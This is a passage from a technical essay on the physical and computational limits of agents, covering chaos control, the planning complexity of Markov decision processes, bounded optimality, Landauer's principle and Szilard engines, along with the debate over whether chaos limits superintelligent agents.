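Touchette tested the relation between measurement and control on the *logistic map*, x(n+1) = r x(n)(1 − x(n)), a standard example of chaos. With r set to 3.78, x varies irregularly between about 0.20 and 0.95. If x were exactly 0.735 it would stay there, but any small deviation grows by a factor of 1.78 at each step.

Touchette used a method that Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published in 1990 to hold x near this point. The controller waits until x falls between 0.725 and 0.745, which a chaotic trajectory eventually does. It then changes r in proportion to the distance from the target, with a gain of 7, so r never changes by more than 2%. Each correction reduces that distance to about 40% of its previous size. The method still kept x within a band around the target when the controller could measure x only in steps of 0.02.

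He also followed about 10,000 trajectories that started very close together and measured the entropy of their positions. Without control, the entropy rose by roughly the Lyapunov exponent at each step until the trajectories spread over most of the available range. Once the controller switched on, the entropy dropped and then stayed nearly constant. In a later version of the experiment, Touchette and Lloyd switched the controller off after 100 steps, and the instability returned at once.

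The remaining entropy depends on the sensor. Suppose the controlled values spread evenly over a band of width ε, and the sensor locates x to within an interval of width m. The sensor then provides log₂(ε/m) bits. To keep the entropy constant, the number of bits must be at least the Lyapunov exponent, so ε must be at least m times the average stretching factor per step. Touchette and Lloyd tested this for four values of r.

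| r | Lyapunov exponent (bits per step) | Smallest ε/m by this argument | Stretching factor at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5950 | 0.25 | 1.19 | 1.60 |
| 3.6825 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.68 |
| 3.7825 | 0.59 | 1.51 | 1.78 |
| 3.9290 | 0.79 | 1.73 | 1.93 |

In the simulations, the bands were always somewhat wider than this minimum. Touchette and Lloyd attribute the gap to approximations, such as the assumption that x is spread evenly over the band. The last column suggests that the gap also arises because the Lyapunov exponent averages the stretching over the whole trajectory, while a controlled system stays near its target, where the stretching factor is r − 2. This factor sets a stricter minimum in all four cases, but it stays below 2, so one bit per step is still enough in principle.

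A sensor with normally distributed errors left a much wider spread than the theorem requires. The controller responds to the sensor's errors as if they were real deviations, as the cart's controller did when it moved the cart the full distance its sensor showed.

### Does chaos limit very capable agents?

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos limits what even an agent with unlimited intelligence can achieve at some tasks. Better measurements extend a forecast only logarithmically, and beyond about ten days, weather simulations do worse than historical averages for the same place. Extra intelligence is less useful to an agent that can't base its plans on forecasts. They accept that such an agent may still be able to predict a chaotic system's statistics.

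AI Impacts' main example is pinball. Its *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* describes a ball bouncing without friction among three round disks, each with a radius of 2 centimetres and at least 5 centimetres from the others. If the ball hits a disk slightly off its expected line, it leaves at a different angle, and the error grows at least fivefold by the next disk. An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, which is more than the radius of a disk. Since nobody can launch a ball with an error smaller than an atom, AI Impacts concludes that no intelligence can keep it among the disks for more than 12 bounces.

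The calculation is sound, but the conclusion about skill depends on the rules of this version of the game. The player can't touch the ball after launch, so no policy can correct its path. When the ball bounces straight back and forth between two of the disks, small errors grow by a factor of about 6.9 per bounce. A player who could see the ball and nudge it after every bounce could keep it on that path indefinitely with a little more than 2.8 bits of information per bounce.

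Real pinball players do get feedback. Professionals can play for days without losing a ball, according to the writer Gwern, whom a commenter quotes in the discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* on the internet forum LessWrong. AI Impacts had already explained that they do this by catching the ball with the flippers and aiming for ramps that return it predictably, avoiding the chaotic parts of the table. AI Impacts treats this as evidence of the limit, while its critics point out that the players' scores hardly suffer.

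As the critics also argue, the sensitivity that spoils forecasts makes a system easy to steer, because small pushes can have large effects. But to choose which effect a push will have, the agent must know the system's state precisely. For example, if a number doubles at every step, a push of one part in 1,024 is enough to move it anywhere in its range ten steps later. To choose even which eighth of the range it lands in, the agent must know the starting value to one part in 8,192.

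Experiments support the critics when the agent has a good model and observes the system often. Touchette's controller held the logistic map in place by changing one parameter by less than 2%. The lecture notes *Controlling Chaos* add that a controller can make the same system repeat with different periods by changing the pattern of its small pushes.

In 2022, Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun tried a similar idea on a three-variable model by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. The model's trajectories circle within one of two "wings" and switch between them at irregular times. In their *control simulation experiment*, a forecaster receives noisy observations of a simulated system and gives it small pushes to keep it from switching. With longer forecasts, pushes smaller than 3% of the observation error kept the system in the chosen wing. In 2023, Sun, Miyoshi and Serge Richard used the approach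 to reduce the number of extreme events in 100-year runs of a 40-variable model of weather around a circle of latitude. In both cases the forecaster knew the system's equations, an advantage nobody has with the real atmosphere.

Larger systems also need more actuators. In *Pinning Control of Spatiotemporal Chaos*, Grigoriev, Cross and Schuster (1997) controlled a row of linked chaotic units by acting on only some of them. They found that the minimum density of control sites depends on the strength of the noise. An agent trying to steer the weather would have to act often and in many places.

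AI Impacts accepts much of this. In *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), it says an agent could partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, if it adjusted its inputs daily. According to another of its pages, *Chaos in Humans* (2023), an agent controlling a chaotic system must supply inputs of the same kind as the noise that the chaos amplifies, and must do so before errors grow much. AI Impacts argues that if chaos in the brain amplifies the random motion of atoms, completely controlling a person would require atom-sized inputs inside the brain more than once a second.

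The first condition is stricter than the data-rate theorem requires. When a = 3, the agent waits until a disturbance has measurably changed x and then corrects x, rather than cancelling the disturbance at its source. A controller of a brain could likewise act on larger-scale activity, if it could measure that activity and push it in every unstable direction. The second condition is a real obstacle, because someone who talks to a person every few minutes acts far too rarely to correct errors that double in less than a second.

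People still disagree about how many important goals depend on chaotic processes that an agent can't observe and correct in time. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence*, a reply on the same forum, objects that the argument from chaos would apply equally to humans, who still plan successfully. On this view, what matters is how much of the world's regularity humans have yet to exploit, which chaos theory doesn't tell us. A capable agent can also look for plans that avoid chaotic processes, as a commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* suggests. These replies don't refute Heninger and Johnson, who claim only that some tasks have low ceilings, but they do show that a general limit on what such an agent could do doesn't follow from that claim.

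One of the pinball commenters adds that speed, accurate prediction and force can substitute for one another, citing fusion reactors, where fast but simple controllers contain a chaotic plasma. Speed is especially valuable when errors grow exponentially. Suppose x starts at 0.01 and triples at every step, and the agent can push it by at most 1 per step. Once x exceeds 0.5, the agent can no longer bring it back. The agent can wait three steps before acting, because x is then 0.27, but after a fourth step x is 0.81 and it is too late. An actuator ten times as strong would let the agent wait only two more steps.

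## How limits on computation shrink what an agent can do

An agent can know everything relevant about its situation and still be unable to reach a state, because it can't work out which action leads there. Suppose a vault has a keypad and a sign showing the number 8,633. The agent knows that the code is the smaller of the two prime numbers whose product is on the sign. This information determines the code, but the agent still has to work it out. If it tries the primes in order, it succeeds with the 24th, because 8,633 is 89 × 97.

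Now suppose each prime has 300 digits. A computer can multiply two such primes in a fraction of a second, so making the lock and checking a proposed code are both easy. Finding the primes from their product is much harder. About 10²⁹⁷ primes have 300 digits or fewer, far too many to try in order. Faster methods exist, but much of the encryption on the internet has relied on the expectation that none of them is fast enough to break it.

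The agent lacked 50 bits of information at the machine with the random 50-bit password, but it lacks none at the vault, so limits measured in bits of information don't rule out success. The open vault is in the agent's reachable set, and by Wang's definition the agent even knows how to open it, because one sequence of key presses works in every state it considers possible. Ordinary probability theory doesn't represent the agent's difficulty either, because it assumes an ideal reasoner that gives probability 1 to everything that follows from what it knows, including the code. *Embedded Agency* lists *logical uncertainty*, which covers this kind of doubt, among the open problems for agents that are part of their world.

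In cryptography, a *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to invert. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) gives a standard definition. Let f be a function of n-bit strings that a computer can calculate in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of n. Then f is one-way if every polynomial-time method, given f(x) for a random x, has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces f(x). "Negligible" means that for any number c, the chance is below 1/nᶜ once n is large enough.

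This definition describes how the difficulty grows as codes get longer, so it doesn't guarantee that a lock of any particular length is hard to open. An agent that tests a billion codes per second can try every 50-bit code in 13 days, but it would need about 10²² years to try every 128-bit code.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and Finzi and colleagues still treated their existence as an assumption in January 2026. A proof would settle the P versus NP problem by showing that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. The evidence for the assumption is that people have tried for decades, without success, to invert the functions that banks and governments rely on. Particular candidates can still fail. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could factor numbers in polynomial time, so the vault is secure only against agents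 that lack such a computer.

### How hard it is to find a plan

Most worlds contain no deliberate lock, but planning in them can still take too long. The standard model of such planning is a *Markov decision process*, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each next state, and the agent collects rewards along the way.

An agent that always sees the state can plan backwards. It first finds the best action in every state for the last step, then uses those results to find the best action for the step before, and so on. For the robot on the 8 by 8 board with a horizon of 14 steps, this requires evaluating 64 × 5 × 14 = 4,480 combinations of cell, action and time. Checking every possible sequence of 14 actions would require evaluating about 6.1 billion sequences. If each action could lead to any cell with some probability, planning backwards would still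 take only about 287,000 multiplications.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, note that a Markov decision process can be solved in polynomial time for both finite and infinite horizons. They prove that this problem is among the hardest that can be solved in polynomial time, so using many processors in parallel most likely can't speed it up greatly. If the outcome of every action is certain, however, many processors can solve it very fast.

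"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of states, which doubles with each true-or-false fact that the model includes. When a world is described very compactly, such as by a list of rules about individual facts, finding the best policy can take more than polynomial time in the length of the description. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (2000) prove this in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* without relying on any unproved assumption.

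If the agent sees only part of the state, planning becomes *PSPACE-complete*, even for horizons no longer than the number of states. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these. Most researchers expect them to have no polynomial-time solution, but this too is a conjecture.

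A game with a logical formula shows where the difficulty comes from. The formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and a clause is true if at least one of its parts is true. Before the game, one clause is picked at random. The agent then sets x₁, a coin toss sets x₂, the agent sets x₃, and so on. The agent succeeds if the picked clause is true at the end.

The task is easy if the agent knows which clause chance picked, but an agent that doesn't know can be certain of success only if it makes every clause true at once, however the coins fall. Deciding whether this is possible is PSPACE-complete. With 50 variables and 200 clauses, about 20,000 states are enough, because the state records only the chosen clause, the next variable and whether the clause is already true. But the agent's last choice may depend on 24 coin tosses, which can fall in nearly 17 million ways. A computer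 can go through these histories one at a time with little memory, but their number grows exponentially with the horizon.

### Plans of unlimited length

A blind agent is the extreme case of partial observation. Even if it knows all the probabilities in a world with finitely many states, no algorithm can correctly determine in every case whether some sequence of actions, with no limit on its length, leads to a goal state with a probability above one half. Such a question is called *undecidable*. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) presents two proofs of this result. Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda published the first in 1969. Anne Condon and Richard Lipton sketched the second in 1989, and Madani, Hanks and Condon later published it in detail.

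Condon and Lipton's proof uses *two-counter machines*, which have finitely many internal states and two counters that they can raise, lower and compare with zero. These machines can compute anything an ordinary computer can, and no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it halts. In the proof, each action of the agent writes one symbol, and the agent can reach the goal only by writing the full record of a run that halts. The world can check most of the record with finite memory, such as whether each internal state correctly follows the one before. It can't check the counters this way because they may grow too large for any fixed memory.

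Coin tosses solve this problem. Suppose the agent writes a record in which two counts, i and j, should be equal. The world runs a contest between two sides, each with two sets of coins, and a side wins if all the coins in one of its sets land heads. The side called "different" has one set of 2i coins and another of 2j. The side called "same" has two sets of i + j coins. If i equals j, the sides are equally likely to win. If the counts differ by d, "different" is more likely to win by a factor of about (2ᵈ + 2⁻ᵈ)/2. The world can also check that both counts leave the same remainder when divided by 1,000. *The unbounded power of randomness* (Lipton, 2009) explains that unequal counts that pass this check differ by at least 1,000, which makes the factor enormous. This takes little memory, because the world only has to remember the remainders and whether each set of coins has come up all heads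 so far.

A side wins a whole record only if it wins every comparison in it. This is rare, so the agent has to write the record many times. The agent fails if "different" wins the first ten records that either side wins, and otherwise reaches the goal. If the machine halts, an agent that keeps writing the correct record reaches the goal with a probability of 1,023 in 1,024. If the machine never halts, every record contains a mistake, "different" wins practically every time, and every plan almost certainly fails. No algorithm can give even a rough estimate of the best probability of success, because it could then distinguish these two cases and decide which machines halt, which is impossible.

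Planning can be undecidable even in a small world. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (Rote, 2024) constructs a world with seven states and fixed rules, in which only the starting probabilities vary. No algorithm can decide, for every choice of those probabilities, whether some plan gives a particular state a probability above 1/7. This matters less in practice than the world's small size suggests. Every long plan brings all seven probabilities close to 1/7, so the answer can depend on differences too small for any agent to care about.

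An agent can still eventually find a good plan, if one exists, by going through all plans in order of length and calculating each one's probability of success. But no formula that a computer can evaluate gives, for every world, how long the agent has to search before giving up. The shortest good plan may also take longer to carry out than the agent will exist.

### What the hardest cases leave open

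Proofs of this kind concern the hardest worlds, which an agent may never encounter. For example, a robot looking for a mark on the floor faces a partially observable problem, but it can solve it by visiting every cell.

Approximate plans can also be much easier to find. Suppose each clause in the formula game has three different variables. An agent that sets its variables by tossing coins, with no planning, makes the chosen clause true seven times in eight. Raising that chance to certainty is the hard part.

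An agent that values distant rewards less can ignore the distant future. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%. Everything after the first 44 steps adds less than 0.1 to a total that could be as high as 10. The agent can therefore get within 0.1 of the best possible total by planning 44 steps ahead, which is a finite but possibly very long calculation.

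According to *Quantum partially observable Markov decision processes* (2014), the infinite-horizon problem becomes decidable if the question is whether an agent has a policy that is certain to reach a goal state, unless the world's states are quantum states. To be certain of success, the agent only has to track which states are possible, not how probable they are, and a world with seven states has only 127 non-empty sets of possible states.

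The vault differs from all these cases because a one-way function must be hard to invert for nearly every input. A person who wants to keep an agent out can pick two large primes at random and be confident that the resulting lock will be hard to open. The proofs about planning give no such method for producing hard worlds.

### When to stop thinking

The world changes while an agent thinks. Take again an unstable quantity x that the world multiplies by a at each step. If the agent measures x to within 0.01 and then thinks for τ steps before acting, the measurement error can grow to 0.01|a|^τ by the time it acts. But thinking improves the action. Suppose the agent's calculation of the right push is off by 1 at first, and each step of thinking cuts this error to a quarter of its size. The two errors together can be as large as 0.01|a|^τ + 4^(−τ).

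| Steps of thinking | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.010 | 1.010 | 1.010 |
| 1 | 0.260 | 0.270 | 0.280 |
| 2 | 0.073 | 0.103 | 0.153 |
| 3 | 0.026 | 0.096 | 0.286 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 0.164 | 0.814 |

When a is 1, errors don't grow, and more thinking always helps. When a is 2, the agent should act after three steps, and when a is 3, after two. With a computer twice as fast, each step of thinking cuts the calculation error to a sixteenth. The agent should then act after one step when a is 3, and its largest error falls from 0.153 to 0.093.

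The agent could avoid most of this loss by deciding in advance what to do for each possible reading, then measuring again just before it acts. This saves time at the moment of action but requires more memory. A table that lists an action for every possible series of 20 yes-or-no observations has about a million entries, and one for every series of 40 has about a trillion.

A constant delay also limits how closely an agent can control x, even with perfect measurements. Suppose a disturbance can fall anywhere in a range of width w at each step, and the agent always responds τ steps late. By the time a response takes effect, the agent's uncertainty about x has width w(1 + |a| + … + |a|^τ). For a = 3, the width is w with no delay, 4w with a one-step delay and 13w with a two-step delay.

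### Worlds too large to store

Memory limits an agent's picture of the world as well as its plans. To keep an exact belief about 30 true-or-false facts, an agent has to store about a billion probabilities, which take up 8.6 gigabytes at eight bytes each. For 300 facts, it would need more probabilities than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Storing a single state exactly takes only one bit per fact, but an agent smaller than its world can't store even one state of the whole world this way. It therefore needs a description that merges states without hiding differences that matter for its goal. *Embedded Agency* lists as unsolved the related problem of how an agent should combine descriptions of one world at different levels of detail.

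Limited memory can make planning easier in one respect, because there are fewer policies to consider. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best policy with a short description, over a finite number of steps, is in a complexity class contained in PSPACE and probably smaller than it. An algorithm can propose a small policy and calculate its expected reward without considering a separate choice for every history. The best small policy may get less reward than the best policy overall.

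### The best program for a given machine

If an agent can't always take the best action, theorists need another standard for judging how well it acts. I. J. Good suggested in 1971 that an agent should maximise expected utility after subtracting the utility it loses by deliberating. But working out how much to deliberate also takes time, possibly more than the original decision.

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid this regress by judging programs instead of individual decisions. They call a policy *feasible* for a machine if some program running on that machine produces every action at the right time. A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program for the same machine achieves a higher expected utility in the environments the agent may face:

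best program = argmax V(l, M, **E**),

where l ranges over the programs that machine M can run, and V is a program's expected utility over the set of environments **E**.

In chess, a policy of always making the best move exists mathematically, but a program that searches every continuation to the end of the game can't follow it because its time runs out before it moves. Russell and Subramanian consider a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, which can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs. At least one of these programs must have the best expected results under tournament rules, although nobody knows which.

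For simpler tasks, it is possible to construct the best program. One example is a machine that reads addresses on letters and must send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Its program can run several procedures in turn and use the best answer it has when time runs out. Suppose one procedure has a quality of 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, another has a quality of 0.5 and takes 5, and a third has a quality of 0.7 and takes 7. With a known deadline of 7 seconds, the agent should run only the slowest. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds, running only the slowest gives an average quality of 0.21, because it often doesn't finish. Running all three from fastest to slowest gives 0.25. If there is no deadline but each second lowers the answer's value by a fixed amount, the agent should run the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting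 that loss.

Bounded optimality doesn't count the work of finding the program, which someone has to do before the agent starts. If **E** contains only the vault with 8,633 on its sign, the best program enters 89 without calculating anything. The same is true of a vault with 300-digit primes, since some program has the right code built in. Under this definition, the lock becomes an obstacle only if **E** contains so many vaults that the machine can't store all their codes.

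### Paying for a departure from habit

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, put a price on deliberation. The agent has a default policy p₀, which it follows if it doesn't think, and a utility U(x) for each action x. It then chooses the policy p that maximises

Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/p₀(x)).

The second sum is the KL divergence D(p‖p₀) in natural logarithms, so each bit of departure from the default costs 0.69/β in utility. This form of the price follows from three assumptions: the cost of a change depends only on probabilities, costs add up over successive changes, and less probable changes cost more. The best policy is

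p(x) = p₀(x) e^(βU(x)) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose going left has a utility of 1, going right has a utility of 0, and the default is to toss a coin.

| β | Chance of going left | Departure from default | Utility after paying the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 50% | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 bits | 0.62 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.72 bits | 0.79 |
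| very large | 100% | 1 bit | 1.00 |

The agent's default strongly affects what it does. If it goes left 1% of the time by habit, then at β = 3 it still goes left only 17% of the time.

Calculating this policy would bring back the problem of deliberating about deliberation, but Ortega and Braun's agent can instead draw options at random from its default, keep the best so far and stop when its resources run out. In one of their examples, options have values from 1 to 10, mostly around 5, and each draw reduces the agent's payoff by 0.02. The agent does best to stop after about 35 draws, when another draw would on average raise the best value by less than 0.02.

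They interpret β as a measure of how many draws the agent makes, but β can be far smaller than the number of draws. Suppose a 50-bit code opens a door to a prize of utility 1, and the default gives every code the same probability. By the formula, a β of about 35 gives the agent an even chance of entering the right code. An agent that draws codes at random needs about 780 trillion draws for the same chance.

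The penalty also depends only on how far the policy moves, not on how hard it is to work out where to move. Choosing the right code incurs the same 50-bit penalty whether the sign shows the code backwards or shows the output of a one-way function applied to it. Ortega and Braun leave the relation between their penalties and the time and memory algorithms use to future work.

### What a time-limited observer can learn

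Finzi and colleagues measure information in a way that depends on computing time. They consider all programs that can, within a time limit T, assign probabilities to some data and generate similar data. Each program describes the data in two parts, the program itself and the bits needed to encode the data using its probabilities. They choose the program that makes the average total length as short as possible. The length of this program is the *epiplexity*, which measures the patterns that an observer with this time limit can use. The average length of the encoded data is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

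Time-bounded entropy, the uncertainty that remains for an observer with limited computing time, reflects how hard a function is to invert. Let f be a one-way function that pairs each n-bit input x with a different n-bit output y. With unlimited time, an observer can compute either one from the other, so no uncertainty remains. A polynomial-time observer is more uncertain about x given y than about y given x, and as n grows the gap exceeds any fixed multiple of log n. If the average uncertainty about x were only c log₂ n bits, the observer could draw a guess from its own probabilities and be right at least one time in nᶜ. By definition, no polynomial-time algorithm can invert a one-way function that often as n grows.

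If one-way functions exist, so do *pseudorandom generators*, which stretch a short random key into a long string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin tosses. A million-bit string made from a 128-bit key has at most 128 bits of ordinary entropy. But for an observer that can't break the generator, the string's time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and its epiplexity is close to zero. The first thousand bits normally give the observer enough information to identify the key and predict the rest, but it doesn't have enough time to do the computation.

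Finzi and colleagues also trained neural networks to predict rows of 64 black or white cells after 48 steps of a simple local rule. The networks quickly learned to predict one rule and made no progress on another. They kept improving slowly on a third, from which they learned the most structure. In another experiment, the researchers hid some of the starting cells from the network. The computation it needed to reach the best possible predictions grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the network tried every way of filling them in.

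A larger model can be useful when computing time is short. An observer with unlimited time can predict Conway's Game of Life by applying its short rule repeatedly. When time is limited, the observer may do better to learn about "gliders" and other patterns that move and collide in regular ways, so its model can contain more than the rule itself.

Epiplexity doesn't measure whether the patterns are relevant to a particular task, as Finzi and colleagues point out. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) adds that a high value doesn't guarantee success at any goal. An agent could learn a great deal about the vault's construction and still not know the code. The time limit in the definition applies only to running the program. As with bounded optimality, finding the program may take far longer.

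## What energy limits add

Finding a plan and carrying it out both take energy as well as time. Control theory gives the least input energy needed to reach a given state, and this minimum depends on the system the agent is steering. Thermodynamics adds a minimum energy for discarding information, which applies to every machine, however it is built.

### The heat released by erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat into the surroundings, where T is the temperature above absolute zero and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

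Bennett explains why in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*. At the microscopic level, the laws of physics never turn two different states into the same state. Erasing a one-bit memory appears to do this, because it leaves a 0 whether the memory held a 0 or a 1. The difference between the two must therefore persist somewhere else, usually in the random motion of the surroundings, which is heat. A program also discards a bit if it can reach the same instruction by two routes and keeps no record of which it took.

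The robot on the walled board erases information about its own position. Seven moves left and seven down reduce its 64 possible positions to one, so they must release at least 6 kT ln 2 of heat, or 1.7 × 10⁻²⁰ joules at room temperature. If the robot bounced off the walls without losing energy, it wouldn't settle in the corner. On the wrapping board, a fixed series of moves never brings two possible positions together, so the minimum heat is zero. Touchette and Lloyd give the general rule that when a blind policy lowers a system's entropy, the entropy of the controller and its environment must rise by at least as much.

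Erasing a random bit while releasing the minimum heat wastes nothing, since the heat carries away exactly the entropy that the memory loses, and an agent can recover the work by running the process backwards. But most of the bits a computer erases follow from its input, so they are not random. Erasing one of these still releases the heat, without reducing any real uncertainty.

Experiments agree with Landauer's principle. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, stored a bit in the position of a tiny particle that light could hold in either of two places. The average heat released by erasing the bit fell to kT ln 2 as they slowed the erasure. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) reports a result consistent with the limit for small magnets, which are closer to practical computer memory. *Physical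 Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment in which moving charge through a resistor without erasing known information released far less heat than kT ln 2.

The figure of kT ln 2 depends on the memory's two states being physically alike. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes an experiment in which erasing a bit from an asymmetric memory took less work than kT ln 2.

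### Turning information into work

Leo Szilard described the reverse process in 1929. His engine is a box that contains a single gas molecule and has the same temperature as its surroundings. An agent slides a partition into the middle and finds out which half the molecule is in. It then hangs a weight from the partition so that the molecule, by pushing the partition towards the empty half, lifts the weight. In a volume V, one molecule exerts an average pressure of kT/V. As its space grows from half the box to the whole box, it does work of

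∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2.

One bit of information lets the agent turn kT ln 2 of heat from the surroundings into work. The agent can then put the partition back and start again.

The second law of thermodynamics rules out turning heat at a single temperature into work with no other effect. The engine does not break this law, because the agent's memory has also changed and now holds "left" or "right". Before the memory can record another result, the agent has to reset it, which takes at least the kT ln 2 of work that the engine gained.

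The philosophers John Earman and John Norton proposed a way around this. Their agent has one routine for "left" and another for "right". Within each routine, the agent knows what its memory holds, so it can reset the memory without erasing anything unknown. Bennett replies that both routines then return to the same first instruction, which merges two states just as erasure does. He finds more merit in their other objection, that Landauer's principle depends on the second law and so can't independently explain why the engine fails. He accepts that the principle is in a sense a restatement of that law, but still finds it useful for identifying which step requires energy.

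Physicists also disagree about which step of the cycle must produce entropy. *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) attributes it to measuring where the molecule is. Bennett points to explicit designs for mechanisms that could make this measurement without releasing heat. On both accounts, the engine produces no net work over a full cycle.

In *Experimental realization of a Szilard engine with a single electron*, Koski, Maisi and colleagues (2014) built such an engine from two metal islands at about a tenth of a degree above absolute zero. An extra electron was equally likely to be on either island. A detector located it, a rapid voltage change trapped it on that island, and a slow return to the original voltage drew heat from the surroundings. Over 2,944 cycles, the engine extracted an average of 0.75 kT ln 2 per cycle, and about 0.9 kT ln 2 when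 the feedback worked correctly. Without the measurement, the same cycle would have consumed 1.55 kT ln 2 on average.

Touchette and Lloyd apply their theorem on entropy to engines of this kind. Let Q be the heat that a controller working in cycles extracts at temperature T. Then

Q ≤ Q(best blind) + kT ln 2 × I(X;A),

so each bit of information about the system allows at most kT ln 2 more heat than the best blind policy could extract. This limit leaves out the later cost of resetting the controller's memory.

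Suppose the sensor in Szilard's engine reports the wrong half one time in ten, which leaves 0.53 bits of information. The agent can't let the partition travel all the way, because when the sensor is wrong, the partition would have to squeeze the molecule into zero volume. The agent should stop the partition when the reported half has grown to 90% of the box. It then gains 0.59 kT of work nine times in ten and loses 1.61 kT one time in ten. The average gain is 0.37 kT, or 0.53 kT ln 2, which is exactly the maximum that 0.53 bits of information allow.

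These limits apply to work drawn from heat at one temperature. If energy is already stored somewhere, a few bits can release far more. The 33 bits that open Maisy's safe would yield about 10⁻¹⁹ joules in a Szilard engine, but if the safe contains a charged AA battery, they give her access to about 10,000 joules.

### The energy needed to try every code

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for exhaustive search if the machine erases at least one bit for each code it tries. At room temperature, trying all 2¹²⁸ 128-bit codes then takes at least about 10¹⁸ joules, roughly the world's electricity use over three days. For 256-bit codes, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules. Converting the Sun's mass into energy would yield about 2 × 10⁴⁷ joules, enough to try every 225-bit code.

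This calculation rules out one way of searching on one kind of machine. An agent might avoid the cost in several ways.

**Reversible computation.** A machine needn't erase anything during the search. It can test a code, copy the code to a blank register if the test succeeds, and then run the test backwards to clear its working memory. It moves to the next code by adding 1 to a counter, which is reversible because subtracting 1 undoes it. Bennett explains that a machine can do any deterministic computation in reversible steps if it keeps a copy of the input, often without using much more time or memory. The machines he models move by random thermal motion under a weak driving force, and the heat they release per step approaches zero as they slow down. His models leave out hardware errors, however, and a machine that corrects its errors has to discard information about them.

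Colder surroundings reduce the minimum energy for each erasure, which is proportional to temperature. In deep space, at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, each erasure takes about 110 times less energy than at room temperature. Trying every 256-bit code there would still take the mass-energy of about 17 million Suns. Cooling the computer with a refrigerator doesn't help, because running the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the computer saves.

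A quantum computer using Grover's algorithm can find a 256-bit code in about 2¹²⁸ steps. Even if each step used kT ln 2 of energy, the total would fall to about 10¹⁸ joules. The quantum computer's advantage in energy is smaller than its advantage in steps, because slow, reversible classical computers can in principle match how its energy use grows with the length of the code.

Knowing a problem's structure can greatly shorten the search for a solution. If Maisy's safe clicked whenever she dialled a correct digit, she would need at most 100 attempts instead of ten billion. An algorithm that exploits a weakness in a code likewise avoids most of the search.

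Overwriting an old 256-bit record with the answer requires only about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules by Landauer's principle. The other 10⁵⁶ joules come from the search method, and nobody has proved that every method must erase so much information.

### Agents that live on what they can predict

An agent's surroundings can also supply energy. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (Fiderer, Barth and colleagues, 2025) calculates the most work an agent can extract when its actions affect what it observes next. In each round, the agent's action is a symbol on a physical carrier, such as a particle in one of two positions. The environment receives the carrier and supplies the next symbol, which the agent observes. The agent then updates its memory and replaces the observed symbol with its next action. Both the agent and the environment have finite memories.

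The agent gains work by turning a symbol it can predict into one it can't, just as Szilard's agent gains work when a molecule in a known half spreads through the box. Write S for the observation, A for the action and M for the agent's memory just before it observes S. In units of kT ln 2, the average work per round is at most

H(A|M) − H(S|M),

the uncertainty that the memory leaves about the action minus the uncertainty it leaves about the observation. The *work capacity* of an environment is the highest long-run average that any agent with a finite memory can achieve, or at least come arbitrarily close to. With two symbols, it lies between 0 and 1.

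If the environment returns every action unchanged, the two uncertainties are equal and the work capacity is zero. If the environment ignores actions, the agent should predict its observations as well as it can, and choose its actions at random without remembering them. For example, suppose such an environment always produces a 0 after a 1, and produces either symbol with equal probability after a 0. An agent that remembers the last symbol can extract 0.33 units of work per round, compared with 0.08 for an agent without memory.

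Prediction can reduce the work an agent can extract from its environment when its actions have consequences. In one of Fiderer and colleagues' examples, the environment returns a 0 after action 0, and a 0 or a 1 at random after action 1. To predict its next observation as well as possible, the agent has to remember which action it took.

| Policy | Uncertainty about the action | Uncertainty about the observation | Work per round |
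|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin and remember the action | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Toss a coin and forget the action | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Choose 0 with probability 71% and forget the action | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.27 |

The last policy achieves the work capacity. An agent that remembers its actions never gains work here, because an action it still remembers is not random relative to its memory. Fiderer and colleagues prove that in this environment, for any memory size, the agents that extract the most work are neither the best predictors nor the ones with the most random actions.

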